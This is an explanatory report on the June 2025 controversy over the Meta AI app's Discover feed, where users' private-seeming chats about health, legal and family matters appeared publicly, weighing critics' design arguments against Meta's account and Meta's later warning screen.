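# The Meta AI app's Discover feed and the accidental publication of private chats, June 2025

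## The Meta AI app and how a chat reached its public feed

In June 2025, journalists and social media users found that the public feed in Meta's new chatbot app contained conversations about illnesses, court cases and love affairs, and that many of the people who posted them seemed not to know that strangers could read them. Meta replied that chats stayed private unless users chose to post them, but critics said the app did not make clear what posting meant.

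### The app and its feed

Meta launched the Meta AI app on 29 April 2025, according to Axios' *New Meta app aims to make AI a social experience* (2025). The company already had a chatbot, the Meta AI assistant, inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The new standalone app emphasized spoken conversation and added social features. In its launch post, Meta (2025) described the Discover feed, which ran both in the app and on the meta.ai website, as "a place to share and explore how others are using AI". Users could browse each other's prompts (whatever someone types, says or uploads to the chatbot) and "remix" them for their own use. According to Song's *Meta's AI app is a nightmarish social feed*, Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president of product, said the company wanted to show newcomers to AI what they could do with it.

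Some users got the Meta AI app without seeking out a chatbot, because Meta used an update to turn Meta View, the companion app for its Ray-Ban Meta glasses, into the Meta AI app. Owners of the glasses, which have a built-in camera and voice assistant, had used Meta View to pair them and import photos. Their photos and settings moved across automatically. In a notice to these owners, Meta promised that the core features would stay the same and presented the Discover feed as one of the additions.

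Meta also meant the assistant to be personal. In the US and Canada, it could draw on a user's Facebook and Instagram activity to shape its answers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in April that a leading use of Meta AI was preparing for difficult conversations with a partner, a friend or someone else the user knew, according to The Washington Post's *Meta AI users confide on sex, God and Trump* (2025). The newspaper found no similar feed at OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Image and video tools such as Midjourney did have public galleries, but people did not use those tools for personal conversations.

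### What "private by default" meant

At launch Meta promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it", and it called users' interactions with the chatbot "private by default" on a help page for glasses owners. "Private by default" means only that other users cannot see a chat unless its author publishes it, and Meta keeps the chat either way.

In early May, a Washington Post columnist tested the app with deliberately sensitive questions and described the results in *Zuckerberg's new Meta AI app gets personal in a very creepy way* (Fowler, 2025). He found that the app stored a transcript or recording of every conversation, along with a "Memory" file of facts about him. After his tests, the file listed natural fertility techniques, divorce, child custody, a payday loan and the laws on tax evasion as his interests. Deleting those memories left the original chats in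 his history, where Meta AI could still use them, so he had to find and delete the chats as well. The app had no temporary mode like ChatGPT's, and users could not exclude their chats from the training of future models.

Fowler complained about what Meta could do with a chat, whereas the June dispute was about who else could read it. A user who was careful about one risk could still be exposed to the other.

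### From a question to the feed

Suppose that in late May a woman called Carol opens the app on her phone and asks whether her new blood pressure tablets could be causing a rash. This invented example follows the steps reporters described in the weeks around the June disclosures.

The chatbot answers, and the exchange goes into her History tab. If she closes the app now, no other user will ever see it.

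The app has a Share button at the top right of the screen, as Gizmodo's *PSA* explained. The Washington Post found that this button did not explicitly show users where their conversation would go or what other people would be able to see. A user might think it will send the answer to her daughter or save a copy. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) attributed the belief that it saves a copy to "many users", but the article includes no interviews with them, and the claim looks like a guess from what was on the feed.

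When Carol taps Share, she sees a preview of her chat as a post, according to Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* (2025). It is less clear what else the screen shows. Android Authority mentioned "a small disclaimer", and Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s discover feed is full of revealing personal info* said Meta apparently warned users, but neither quoted the wording. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, objected on its campaign page *Meta* (2025) that the app had no clear icons to signal a public post and none of the sharing cues familiar from Meta's other apps.

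The last step is a button under the preview, which Gizmodo reports as "post". When Carol taps it, her chat about her rash appears on the Discover feed. Anyone used to social media would expect the button to publish something, but could not tell from the word alone who would see it. Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private* tested a later version, in which the label had become "Post to feed".

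So a user had to tap at least twice after asking a question to make the chat public, and none of these accounts describes a chat that became public without those taps. Some coverage obscured the user's part in this. For example, 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* described the app as "posting users' conversations".

If Carol realised her mistake, she could undo it, but not from the chatbot's main screen. Gizmodo's instructions were to tap the profile icon, then "Data & Privacy", then "Manage your information", then "Make all your prompts visible to only you". The same menu had an option to delete every prompt. When Make Tech Easier tried the visibility setting, it found no way to switch off sharing in general and still publish the occasional chat.

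Carol might have seen a much clearer notice if she had used the meta.ai website instead of her phone. In May, Song found that the website's Share button opened a large window warning her that she was about to post everything publicly, and that she then had to click a separate Post button. She concluded that probably very little of the feed was there by accident. A month later, a BBC report, reprinted by Graphic Online as *Meta AI searches made public*, quoted a pop-up that read "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone". The BBC may well have been quoting the website, because people in the UK could reach Meta AI's standalone version only through a browser at the time. Writing about the app on the same day as the BBC report, Malwarebytes complained that Meta gave users no detailed and easily accessible guidance when they shared.

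These accounts seem to conflict, most likely because the website had a prominent notice and the app had a small one. If so, the website's notice is weak evidence of what somebody like Carol saw on her phone.

### What a post revealed about its author

A post could contain text, images or sound. The sound was often the most revealing part, since people who spoke to the chatbot published a recording of their own voice. The Washington Post described a husband asking aloud how to grow rice indoors for his "Filipino wife". Fast Company, in an article its Middle East edition ran as *Meta’s AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen*, reported a recording of a woman whose question about folic acid also revealed her age and that she was past the menopause. Meta explains on a help page still current in November 2026 that a recording posted with a prompt stays available until the user deletes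 the post.

Glasses owners who updated had to create a Meta AI username, but a first and last name were optional, according to Meta's help page. The profile became publicly visible once the user shared something to Discover or interacted with other people's posts. The Washington Post reported that some real identities were evident on the feed but that people could choose a different username. Other outlets emphasized how easy it was to find people. 404 Media noted that many posters had logged in with Instagram or Facebook. The BBC traced one username and profile picture to the Instagram account of a person who had asked for an image of an animated character wearing only underwear.

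Users could choose a pseudonym, but a stranger could quickly trace a post to anyone who had signed in through Instagram and kept the same name and photo. A pseudonym also didn't hide identifying details in the chat itself. Malwarebytes found a post in which a teacher discussed an upcoming arbitration over the loss of a job, and the chatbot's reply began by greeting the teacher by name.

Strangers could also comment on people's posts, and Song found most of the comments nice and some funny. They could remix a prompt, and the app then notified its original author, which must have been how a few people learned that others could see their posts.

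### Did Instagram settings decide who could see a post?

Reports disagree about which Meta AI activity was public. According to Tom's Guide, the technology site TechCrunch reported that if a person logged in to Meta AI with a public Instagram account, their activity there was public as well. Most other outlets reported that only what a user posted to Discover was public.

Meta's pages support the simpler rule. In the launch post, the notice to glasses owners and the help page, Meta ties visibility to the user's choice to share, and it does not mention Instagram's privacy setting in any of them. On a help page from November 2026, after the Discover feed had gone, Meta likewise lists usernames, names and profile pictures as public, and prompts as visible only to the user. There is also a little direct evidence, because the Malwarebytes writer opened the teacher's post without logging in to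 anything, so at least that post was open to everyone on the web.

The safest conclusion is that posting made a chat public, and that the link to Instagram mattered because it helped strangers work out whose chat it was. Taken literally, the TechCrunch claim would mean that some people's chats became public without a tap on Share, which nothing else in the coverage supports. The claim could still be true in a weaker sense, if having a private Instagram account limited who could see a post. None of these reports describes a test with a private account, which would settle the question.

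### How many people used it

The analytics firm Appfigures put downloads of the Meta AI app at 6.5 million by mid-June. Zuckerberg had said in May that Meta AI had passed one billion monthly active users, but Thurrott noted that this counted people using the assistant across all of Meta's apps. Malwarebytes cited the billion without that qualification in an article about the Discover feed, where a reader could easily mistake it for the number of people at risk.

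Even if every download of the Meta AI app had represented a separate, active user, the app's audience would have been less than 1% of the assistant's. People chatting with Meta AI inside WhatsApp were not using the app with the Discover feed. The download figure is only a rough guide to how many people posted, because it leaves out those who posted from the website and most people who install an app like this probably never post anything.

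### Warnings before June

On 6 May, Cameron Wilson, a reporter at the Australian news site Crikey, posted about people who appeared to be publishing their chats by accident. A University of Sydney article (2025) included his post. In the week after launch, Fast Company called the feed "a slow-motion privacy disaster" and predicted that users would expose deeply personal questions without knowing it. The prediction was good, but the article said little about the taps that took a question to the feed. Meta did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

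Early critics of the app had different worries. The news site Vox called it a "privacy minefield" because the assistant could use information from Facebook and Instagram profiles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, republished the passage as EPIC's *Vox* (2025). Song found reading the feed a bit like eavesdropping but thought accidents were rare. Still, the problem that drew so much attention in June had been described in print about five weeks earlier.

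The main dates up to the middle of June 2025 were these:

- 29 April: Meta launches the app and the Discover feed, and begins moving Meta View users across.
- Early May: Fast Company predicts a privacy disaster.
- 6 May: Wilson posts about apparent accidental publishing.
- 8 May: Vox's "privacy minefield" passage appears on EPIC's site.
- 11 June: Justine Moore, a technology investor, posts screenshots from the feed on X.
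- 12 June: Moore lists medical records, tax records and home addresses among the things she has seen there, and the Mozilla Foundation publishes its campaign page.
- 13 June: the BBC reports on the feed and quotes the pop-up notice.

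## The case that the app's design misled its users

Much of what appeared on the feed was so private that critics thought users could not have meant to publish it, and the critics concluded that the app had failed to tell users they were making their chats public.

### What people found on the feed

Screenshots posted by Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spread on X on 11 June. Her first post described the feed as "almost entirely boomers who seem to have no idea" that strangers could read their conversations. The next day she listed what she had seen in an hour of browsing, including draft apology letters for crimes and confessions of affairs. Gizmodo (2025) reproduced both posts, and its writer then opened the app and found similar material. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider called the feed the "saddest place on the internet", a phrase 404 Media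 quoted with approval.

Many of the posts reporters described were about health. Futurism (2025) found a user who began by asking how to improve their bowel movements. The chatbot gave general tips and asked about diet, lifestyle and any specific problems, and the user then mentioned high cholesterol. Because the chatbot asked follow-up questions, a post could contain more than the user had set out to tell anyone. The BBC report in Graphic Online mentioned a user wondering whether to transition to another gender. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm SocialProof Security, listed "feeling shame with disabilities" among the subjects, according to MediaPost's *Meta AI Personal Chats Appearing In Public Search Feed*.

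Other posts were about legal or financial trouble. Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch saw people asking for help with tax evasion and someone asking whether relatives could be arrested for being close to white-collar crime. The writer Cory Doctorow collected these examples in Pluralistic's *Your Meta AI prompts are in a live, public feed* (2025). Futurism found a request for a "heartfelt" letter to a judge before a sentencing. In a voice recording, another user told the chatbot that they had made about $200,000 the year before and forgotten to file their taxes, and decided to wait until the authorities called.

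People also asked about family and love. The Washington Post described a man who wanted to help a friend come out, and a woman who asked whether her 70-year-old boyfriend could really be a feminist if he offered to cook and clean but never did.

Both Moore and Tobac reported seeing home addresses. One man asked Meta AI to help him find a woman with large breasts. MediaPost reported that when the chatbot failed to post his message in local Facebook groups, he asked it to delete his phone number, and that the exchange appeared on the feed.

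Some recordings were so long or aimless that it is hard to see why anyone would choose to publish them. Futurism found one more than an hour long, in which the user went from talking about American politics to asking for directions from their current location. Moore posted a transcript from a six-minute clip of a man trying to write a poem for his girlfriend.

Strangers could often work out who had written the chats. The 404 Media writer said he could "trivially" match them to real people in almost all the cases he tried.

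These accounts are good evidence that very private conversations were on the feed, but they don't establish how many there were. They also overlap, so adding up their examples would count some people twice. Gizmodo and The Washington Post both described the woman with the boyfriend, and Futurism and The Washington Post both mentioned someone who wanted to congratulate a niece on graduating. The Week (2025) quoted a question about where younger women like older men, which may well have come from the 66-year-old man in Gizmodo's article. None of these reporters estimated what share of the feed was private, and Futurism and 404 Media both saw plenty of harmless AI-generated pictures there.

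Moore's remark about boomers is less well supported. She didn't explain in either of her two posts how she judged people's ages, and the BBC found that several users, presumably students, had uploaded photos of school or university test questions.

### Why critics blamed the design

Tobac argued that people's experience with other chatbots had not led them to expect their questions to be published on a social feed. Miliani (2025), in *Meta AI Makes Search History Public, Raising Privacy Concerns*, quoted her as writing that "humans have built a schema around AI chat bots", meaning a mental model of how they work. Tobac argued that a tool that doesn't match this model has a security problem as well as a design problem, because users will unknowingly publish sensitive information under their own names.

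ChatGPT and Gemini, the app's main rivals, shared chats only through links that users chose to create, as Android Authority pointed out. A share link is a web address that opens a copy of a chat for anyone who has it. Someone who had learned what "share" meant from ChatGPT would expect to get a link and then decide whom to send it to. In Meta's app, tapping "share" began the steps for posting the chat to a public feed.

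People may also confide in a chatbot because it talks like a person. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, told The Washington Post that people automatically respond to a chatbot's humanlike cues as if they were talking to someone. Calli Schroeder, a senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the newspaper that "many people assume there's some baseline level of confidentiality". She said this assumption was false because everything a user submits goes at least to the company hosting the chatbot.

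A small study supports Schroeder. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of recruitment materials to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about it. Participants mistakenly believed that their chats had the same legal protections as conversations with a licensed therapist, such as those under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They also tended to treat emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial details or their location.

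The interviews took place in August and September 2024, before Meta's app existed, and with only 21 volunteers from an online research panel, they cannot show how common the mistake is. Kwesi and colleagues warned that such a panel leans towards younger and more technically skilled people. That skew makes it harder to dismiss the confusion as a problem for the elderly, as Moore's remark about boomers might suggest.

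People told the chatbot so much because they falsely believed their chats were confidential. To explain why they then tapped Share, critics pointed to the app's screens. The share button, which The Washington Post had criticised as vague, did nothing to correct users who expected privacy.

People on Facebook or Instagram learn to recognise the signs that they are about to post something, and the Mozilla Foundation objected because the new app lacked those signs. On 3 July, the foundation added to its petition that the app had "no strong friction to prevent oversharing". Friction means steps or delays that designers add so that people notice what they are about to do.

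An extra step before posting only helps if it tells people something they did not know. This weakens a reply Meta could make, that the app did have friction because users had to go through a preview and a second button. Suppose Carol, the invented user with the rash, believes Share saves a copy of her chat. The preview looks to her like that copy, so she taps "post" to finish, and after two deliberate taps she is still wrong about who will read the chat.

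The critics therefore regarded a tap on "post" as weak evidence of consent. A person who tapped it wanted to do something with the chat, but they consented to publication only if they knew that strangers would see it. According to MediaPost, Moore said that the app did not share chats by default and that people had to hit a button, but she thought many of them believed they were posting to a private journal.

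People may agree to share a message with one audience but not another. The man who asked the chatbot to delete his phone number had apparently been willing to let people in local Facebook groups see his message. He then changed his mind about the number, but it appeared publicly on the feed. The Washington Post described a similar case in which someone whose real name seemed to be visible asked an embarrassing question and then asked the chatbot to delete the exchange. Neither seems to have wanted strangers to read their chats.

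The argument is weakest on the app's use of the word "post." Most people who use social media know that posting makes something visible to others, and this app came from the company that owns Facebook. The critics' best answer is that the word doesn't specify the audience. Facebook users can post to friends only, so a person could understand the word and still expect an audience many millions smaller than the real one.

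The argument is also stronger for the phone app than for the website, where a prominent notice told people that their posts would be public. Some critics ignored warnings. Doctorow wrote that there was no warning about the privacy settings for prompts, but Android Authority, which was also critical of Meta, mentioned a small disclaimer. Futurism quoted Meta's promise that nothing reached the feed unless the user chose to post it, then declared that "nothing could be further from the truth", although its own article described the share icon that users had to tap. These exaggerations are unnecessary, because a small disclaimer can still fail to warn users.

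None of these sources reports testing whether the design misled people, for example by having a few dozen people share a chat in the app and then asking them who would be able to read it. The argument that it did is plausible and fits what was on the feed, but it remains an inference from the published posts and the look of the buttons.

### People who never tapped anything

Many posts revealed things about people other than the users who posted them. Silberling found a user asking for help with a character reference letter for an employee facing legal troubles, and the chat included the employee's first and last name. Even if the user understood the feed and wanted to publish the letter, the employee had not agreed to it, and the user could not consent on the employee's behalf.

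The employee lost their privacy whether the user posted the chat on purpose or by accident, so this harm does not depend on who is right about the buttons. An accidental post took away the user's privacy as well. The employee might never have found out, and could not have used the app's settings to hide the chat, because those settings controlled only a user's own prompts. The notice that the BBC quoted advised people to "avoid sharing personal or sensitive information", which a user could easily take to mean information about themselves.

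People on every social network write about others, often without asking them, but they usually have readers in mind when they write a Facebook post and can leave out a name. A user asking a chatbot for advice has a reason to include the name, the charge and the background, because those details improve the answer. Zuckerberg had said that many people used Meta AI to prepare for difficult conversations. Those chats were almost by definition about someone else, such as a partner, a friend or a boss, so a public feed of them was bound to expose people who had never opened the app.

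Meta had been in trouble over a similar problem before. In an article about Meta's contractors and users' private information, Fortune (2025) mentioned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The data came from a personality quiz app that collected information about quiz takers and their friends. The scandal led to a $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The quiz app gathered friends' data systematically, while Meta AI users typed in details about other people one chat at a time, but in both cases one person's choice exposed information about people who had not agreed to share it.

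These reports document the exposure well, but none describes an employee, partner or friend who suffered because of a post.

### A remark that probably did not come from Meta

A reply attributed to Meta made the company look contemptuous of its users. Miliani wrote that Moore had contacted Meta about the feed, and that the company reportedly found the material "pretty wild" and added that "some people don't read the fine print lol".

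Neither of the Moore posts that Gizmodo reproduced contains this exchange. The remark probably came from the Meta AI chatbot. The Washington Post described a user who asked the chatbot why a "ton of people" were "accidentally posting super personal stuff", and the chatbot's answer included the words "that can be pretty wild". Moore may have asked a similar question and posted the reply, which a writer could easily have mistaken for a statement from the company. The joking tone also fits a chatbot better than a corporate press office. This can't be confirmed without Moore's original post, but the remark should not count as evidence of Meta's attitude.

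The same caution applies to the rest of the chatbot's answer, including the claim that the platform's defaults might make it easy to overshare. That claim is not a reliable admission, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of an app without having information about how the app works. In this case, the default was private.

### Was it like the AOL search leak?

TechCrunch compared the feed with AOL's notorious release of search data, and Doctorow developed the comparison. On 4 August 2006, the internet company posted a file on one of its websites containing about 20 million searches that more than 650,000 people had made over three months. AOL meant the file for researchers and replaced each person's identity with a number. But the searches contained names and other personal details, and readers identified some of the people who had made them. AOL removed the file within days,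 but others had already copied it.

The content is comparable, since in both cases strangers read questions that people would not have asked in front of them. Meta's users were worse off in one respect, because many posts on the Discover feed carried a real name or a familiar username, while AOL's readers had to work out who was behind each number. However, AOL released months of searches for each person, whereas Meta's users exposed only the chats they had posted.

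Fortune (2025) reported in August that Google had indexed chats from Meta AI's Discover feed. People could therefore come across a post through an ordinary web search, without looking at the feed.

The Discover feed differs from AOL's release of user searches in who was responsible for publication. AOL published the searches itself, and its users had no part in it and no chance to prevent it. Meta built the feed and the buttons, but each chat reached the feed because a user tapped them. The comparison assumes that those taps were not a choice to publish, which is the point in dispute.

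Doctorow's other main example has the same weakness. In 2007 Facebook enrolled its users, without having them opt in, in Beacon, a system that published what they did on partner websites. It later paid $9.5 million to settle a lawsuit. Venmo, the payment app that both Doctorow and Gizmodo mentioned, made payments public by default, whereas Meta's chats were private by default.

Gizmodo drew a closer parallel with a search bar that Facebook once introduced, which some people confused with the box for writing posts. They typed what they thought were private searches and, like the Meta AI users, pressed the button that published them.

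## Meta's case that users chose to share, and what is known of their intent

Meta's answer to the critics was that every chat on the Discover feed was there because somebody had put it there.

### Meta's position

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told The Washington Post that chats were private by default and appeared on the feed only after users tapped the share or publish buttons. A spokesperson told Gizmodo much the same. Meta also said that users could later withdraw posts they had made public, according to the BBC report in Graphic Online. On 17 June a spokesperson said in Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* that posting took several steps and that Meta intended some friction in the process. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app* gave Meta's count as four steps but didn't list them. Reporters described two taps with a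 preview in between, so Meta may have been counting the notice or the question itself.

People opted to share "on a prompt-by-prompt basis", according to *Meta's ChatGPT competitor shows how your friends use AI*, so posting one exchange did not publish a user's other chats.

Much of the feed fits Meta's account. 404 Media saw AI-generated pictures of scenes such as a Maltese dog becoming a lifeguard. The Washington Post saw political images and people promoting their businesses, who surely knew they had an audience. Pictures may well have made up most of the feed. The Post also noticed that as the feed became better known, some users seemed to be promoting comical chats on purpose.

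Meta could also have said that reporters were judging users by their own sense of embarrassment. Gizmodo's writer admitted to guessing that two posts about dating and relationships were not meant for the public, explaining that they would rather discuss such things with a therapist or close friend. People ask strangers about their illnesses and marriages on public forums every day. A 66-year-old man who asked where to meet women might have welcomed advice from other users, who could comment on his post. In April, talking about chatbots in general, Zuckerberg had said that when people find something valuable and a critic thinks it is bad, the people using it are usually right.

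This is a reasonable defence of some posts, but it doesn't cover everything Meta seems to have claimed. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Meta's position was that users *know* they are sharing their chats publicly. Roberts described only what users did. The taps are good evidence of that, but they can't show what users expected to happen next. When Gizmodo asked why so many people might have posted by mistake, Meta's spokesperson did not respond.

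### The mistaken claim that chats were public by default

Some coverage wrongly accused Meta of making chats public by default. UnHerd (2025) wrote that the feature "defaults to making all interactions public" unless users changed their settings. CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* likewise said the app opted users in by default and automatically added their chats to the feed.

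Both articles contain evidence that the app did not publish everything by default. UnHerd quoted the notice about "prompts you post", and CPO Magazine described a warning that appeared after a user tapped "Share", followed by a "Post to feed" button. Neither button would have been necessary if the app published everything anyway. TechRadar's *I don't like the idea of my conversations with Meta AI* confused choosing to post with automatic posting when it said that the app prompts users to choose to post publicly "by default".

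The settings menu may have led people to think the app published chats automatically. It had an option to make all public prompts visible only to the user, which sounds like a way to turn that off. But a user who had never posted anything had no public prompts to hide.

Chats were private by default, and the people at risk were those who tapped the sharing buttons without understanding them. If chats had been public by default, as UnHerd claimed, Carol's question about her rash would have reached the feed even if she had closed the app after reading the answer. Every user would have been exposed, and Meta could have solved the problem by changing the default. UnHerd also argued that virtually nobody changes default settings. If so, that supports Meta's case, because the default kept the chats of people who did nothing off the feed.

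The error also made Meta's defense easier. "Private by default" fully answers UnHerd, but it barely addresses Tobac's complaint that people did not expect a chatbot to have a public feed.

### How many posters did not know?

Business Insider wrote to more than 20 people whose chats were on the feed. One replied, and he said he had not meant to publish his. His answer is good evidence that accidental posts happened, but almost no evidence of how common they were. Some of the others may have posted on purpose and had nothing to tell a reporter, while others may have been too embarrassed to answer or never seen the message.

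One other first-hand admission appears in Make Tech Easier's guide to the privacy settings, which mentions an accidental tap on the share or post button. The writer knew what the feed was, so this was presumably a slip of the finger. Meta's extra steps protect fairly well against such slips, since someone who taps Share by accident can back out at the preview.

The steps for sharing a chat are less help to people who misunderstand where it will go. Android Authority and Moore suggested that users thought they were saving a copy or writing in a private journal, and TechRadar suggested that they thought only they or their friends would see the chat. These explanations are plausible, but they are outsiders' accounts of what users believed.

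A few posts contain more direct signs of what users wanted. Engadget's reporter found a man who had added "keep this private" to his public posts, apparently to hide embarrassing chats he had already shared. He clearly did not know how to hide them. He may have misunderstood the feed from the start, or he may have posted knowingly and regretted it.

The Washington Post described a user who asked the chatbot to delete an exchange, but did not say whether the request came before or after the exchange was posted. Posting it just after trying to erase it would be hard to explain except as a mistake, while a request made after posting could reflect regret.

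Some recordings resembled pocket dials, which is strong evidence that the speakers did not mean to record themselves. But publishing a recording took extra taps, so either the phone also registered those in the owner's pocket, or the owner posted the recording later without listening to it. Later posting seems more likely for a recording like the hour-long one that ended with a request for directions.

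Intent is harder to infer from posts that contain the user's own phone number or address. City AM mentioned veterinary bills that showed home addresses. A person who uploads a bill to ask about their pet's treatment can easily forget that their address is printed at the top, even if they know the chat will be public. The man who wanted the chatbot to post his message in Facebook groups presumably included his number so that people could call him.

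Embarrassing subject matter is the weakest evidence that a user shared a chat by accident, and it became weaker once press coverage gave jokers a reason to invent chats. Earlier examples are more trustworthy. Fast Company reported a woman's question about folic acid soon after the launch, when few people would have been inventing chats to get reporters' attention.

Based on this evidence, many people very likely published chats by accident, but we can't tell from it whether they were a large or small share of those who posted.

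### What people expect of a chatbot

Research on other chatbots gives some idea of what users might have expected. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month.

In the survey, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% their finances. The sensitivity ratings favour the critics, because someone who thinks a chat is more private than a social media post is unlikely to knowingly post it.

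Another result is better for Meta. The researchers asked participants how far they agreed that their chats would stay private, on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). The average was 40, below the neutral point of 50, so the typical participant was doubtful. This doesn't fit well with Schroeder's view that many people assume some confidentiality, or with the mental health users' belief that the law protected their chats. But the answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly 28 points, and a sizeable minority probably did expect privacy. People can also distrust a company with their data without expecting strangers to read it.

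Tran and colleagues then gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways, including who got the chats, what for, and whether the user had consented. On average, participants rated the scenarios' appropriateness at 37.6 out of 100. Ratings were about four points lower when the user did not know about the data collection than when the collector had asked for consent in advance. Telling users without asking for consent made no detectable difference compared with asking, and neither did whether the recipient was a hospital, a big technology company or a charity.

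This fits the critics' view that a user's knowledge matters, but four points is a small effect, and the scenarios were hypothetical. None of the recipients was the general public, so the results don't measure how people would feel about a feed that anyone could read. Participants were clearly unwilling to have their chat histories used to make their social media posts more popular (27 out of 100), but close to neutral about using them to improve search results (48).

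The sample had an average age of 36 and overrepresented men, Democrats and people with degrees, so it is a poor guide to the older users Moore thought she saw on the feed.

Users' expectations about privacy may matter less than whether they are thinking about it at the time. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study in which ten computer science students used a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text. The material contained names, addresses and other personal details, and the researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, an on-screen panel flagged sensitive details whenever they tried to send a message, and they became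 more careful.

If computer science students overlook personal details while they are busy, someone worried about a rash could overlook a small disclaimer. But the students were handling invented information, which people have less reason to protect than their own. They all saw the panel in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change. They were also sending messages to a chatbot rather than posting chats to a feed.

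In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 35 participants who discussed sharing controls said they feared exposing themselves by accident. One said such a control would make them less likely to use a chatbot for personal conversations, in case they hit the wrong setting or a glitch shared their information. That study was not about Meta's app either, and participants' fears don't show how often such accidents happen.

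### Why nobody can give a rate

Outsiders could not calculate how often people posted by accident because they knew neither the number of accidental posts nor the total number of posts.

Reporters looked for striking posts and wrote about the ones they found. Moore did not say how many ordinary posts she scrolled past. Fast Company asked readers to imagine "millions" of people unknowingly exposing their questions, but it had no count to support that number. Appfigures had counted only 6.5 million downloads by mid-June, so for millions to have posted by mistake, a large share of the people who had installed the app would have had to do so, unless most of the accidents happened on the website.

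Even a reader who recorded every post they saw would not have had a random sample. In its launch post, Meta promised users "the best prompts people are sharing", which suggests that it selected what they saw. The feed also included posts from users' Instagram and Facebook friends, so two readers could have formed quite different impressions. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a count would miss people who noticed their mistake and withdrew the post.

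How common accidents were also depends on which posts one counts. They could have been rare among all posts, most of which may have been pictures, but common among posts about illness or court cases. Song, who thought there were few accidents, and Moore, who thought the feed was full of them, may both have been partly right.

No systematic study of the feed's posts seems to exist. A good one would have needed a random sample of posts and answers from the people who shared them. Business Insider received only one reply, which suggests those answers would have been hard to get.

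Meta could have come much closer to establishing what users intended. It presumably knows how many chats users posted, how many they withdrew and how soon, and how many people complained. Many withdrawals within minutes of posting would suggest accidents. Withdrawals after 11 June would be harder to interpret, because the publicity may have embarrassed people who had been happy to post.

In an earlier petition, the Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to disclose how many users had unknowingly shared private information. The foundation's later page says that Meta got in touch about the campaign but gives no figure, and none of the outlets that quoted Meta's spokespeople reported one. Meta's records would not show what people believed when they tapped "post". To learn that, Meta would have had to ask them, which it could have done through the app.

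## Meta's changes and whether a warning was enough

Meta and its critics also disagreed about the remedy. A clear warning might have been enough if people posted private chats because the app had not told them who would see them. But if people skip warnings, the only reliable fix was to keep chats off the feed. Meta tried a warning first and replaced the feed about three months later.

### The warning screen

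In mid-June the Meta AI app began showing a warning screen to users who were about to post. Engadget published the full text, including a sentence that the BBC left out when it quoted the message: "Your prompts may be suggested by Meta on other Meta apps." A post could therefore spread beyond the Discover feed, presumably to Facebook or Instagram users who had never opened the Meta AI app.

The Mozilla Foundation called the screen mandatory, so users apparently had to get past it before a chat went public. The screen added a tap to the sharing steps, but the information on it was more useful. Carol, who thinks Share saves a copy of her chat about her rash, would learn that she was wrong if she read the screen's first sentence.

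Engadget found that the warning seemed to appear only the first time a user shared something. Suppose Carol's first post is an AI-generated picture of a dog. She doesn't mind who sees it, so she taps through the warning. When she shares the chat about her rash a week later, the app might not warn her again.

On 3 July the Mozilla Foundation wrote that Meta had used the warning screen only "briefly", and asked the company to make it permanent. Meta may have withdrawn the screen by then. But the warning appeared only once per user, so anyone at the foundation who had posted in June would not have seen it again in July, even if Meta had changed nothing.

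### When the warning appeared

Business Insider reported the warning as new on 16 June, but the BBC had quoted its wording on 13 June and UnHerd on 14 June.

UnHerd's writer most likely copied the warning from the BBC rather than seeing it firsthand. UnHerd left out the same middle sentence as the BBC and echoed the BBC's phrase about a feed "normally associated with social media".

The BBC seems to have seen the warning itself, because what looks like an earlier version of its report, published before Meta had commented, quotes it. But the BBC was probably quoting the website, where Song had seen a prominent notice in May. The dates are consistent if Meta then added the same message to the phone app. In that case the wording existed by 13 June and reached the app by 16 June, perhaps a few days before Business Insider noticed it. A dated screenshot from a phone would show whether this is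 right.

If this is right, Meta gave website users a clear notice weeks before it gave app users one, which makes it harder to argue that the need for it was unforeseeable.

### Fewer chats on the feed

At about the same time, Business Insider and Engadget also noticed that the feed seemed to show AI-generated images and videos and far fewer of the text exchanges that had caused the trouble. Meta did not explain the shift, and its spokesperson did not address Engadget's questions about the new disclaimer.

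A sudden drop in chats on the feed looks more like a decision by Meta about what to display than a change in users' behavior. Some users may have withdrawn their chats or stopped posting them after the publicity, but people who didn't know they had posted anything would have had no reason to withdraw it. Such a decision would have protected people who never read warnings. It would not necessarily have made their chats private, since a post removed from the main feed could still be open to anyone who found it another way.

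Malwarebytes had already described the privacy menu's control for withdrawing all of a user's posts at once on 13 June, so the control was not a response to Business Insider's report. Its label may have become more precise, though. Malwarebytes gave it as "Make all your prompts visible to only you", while Engadget's version a few days later referred to "all public prompts".

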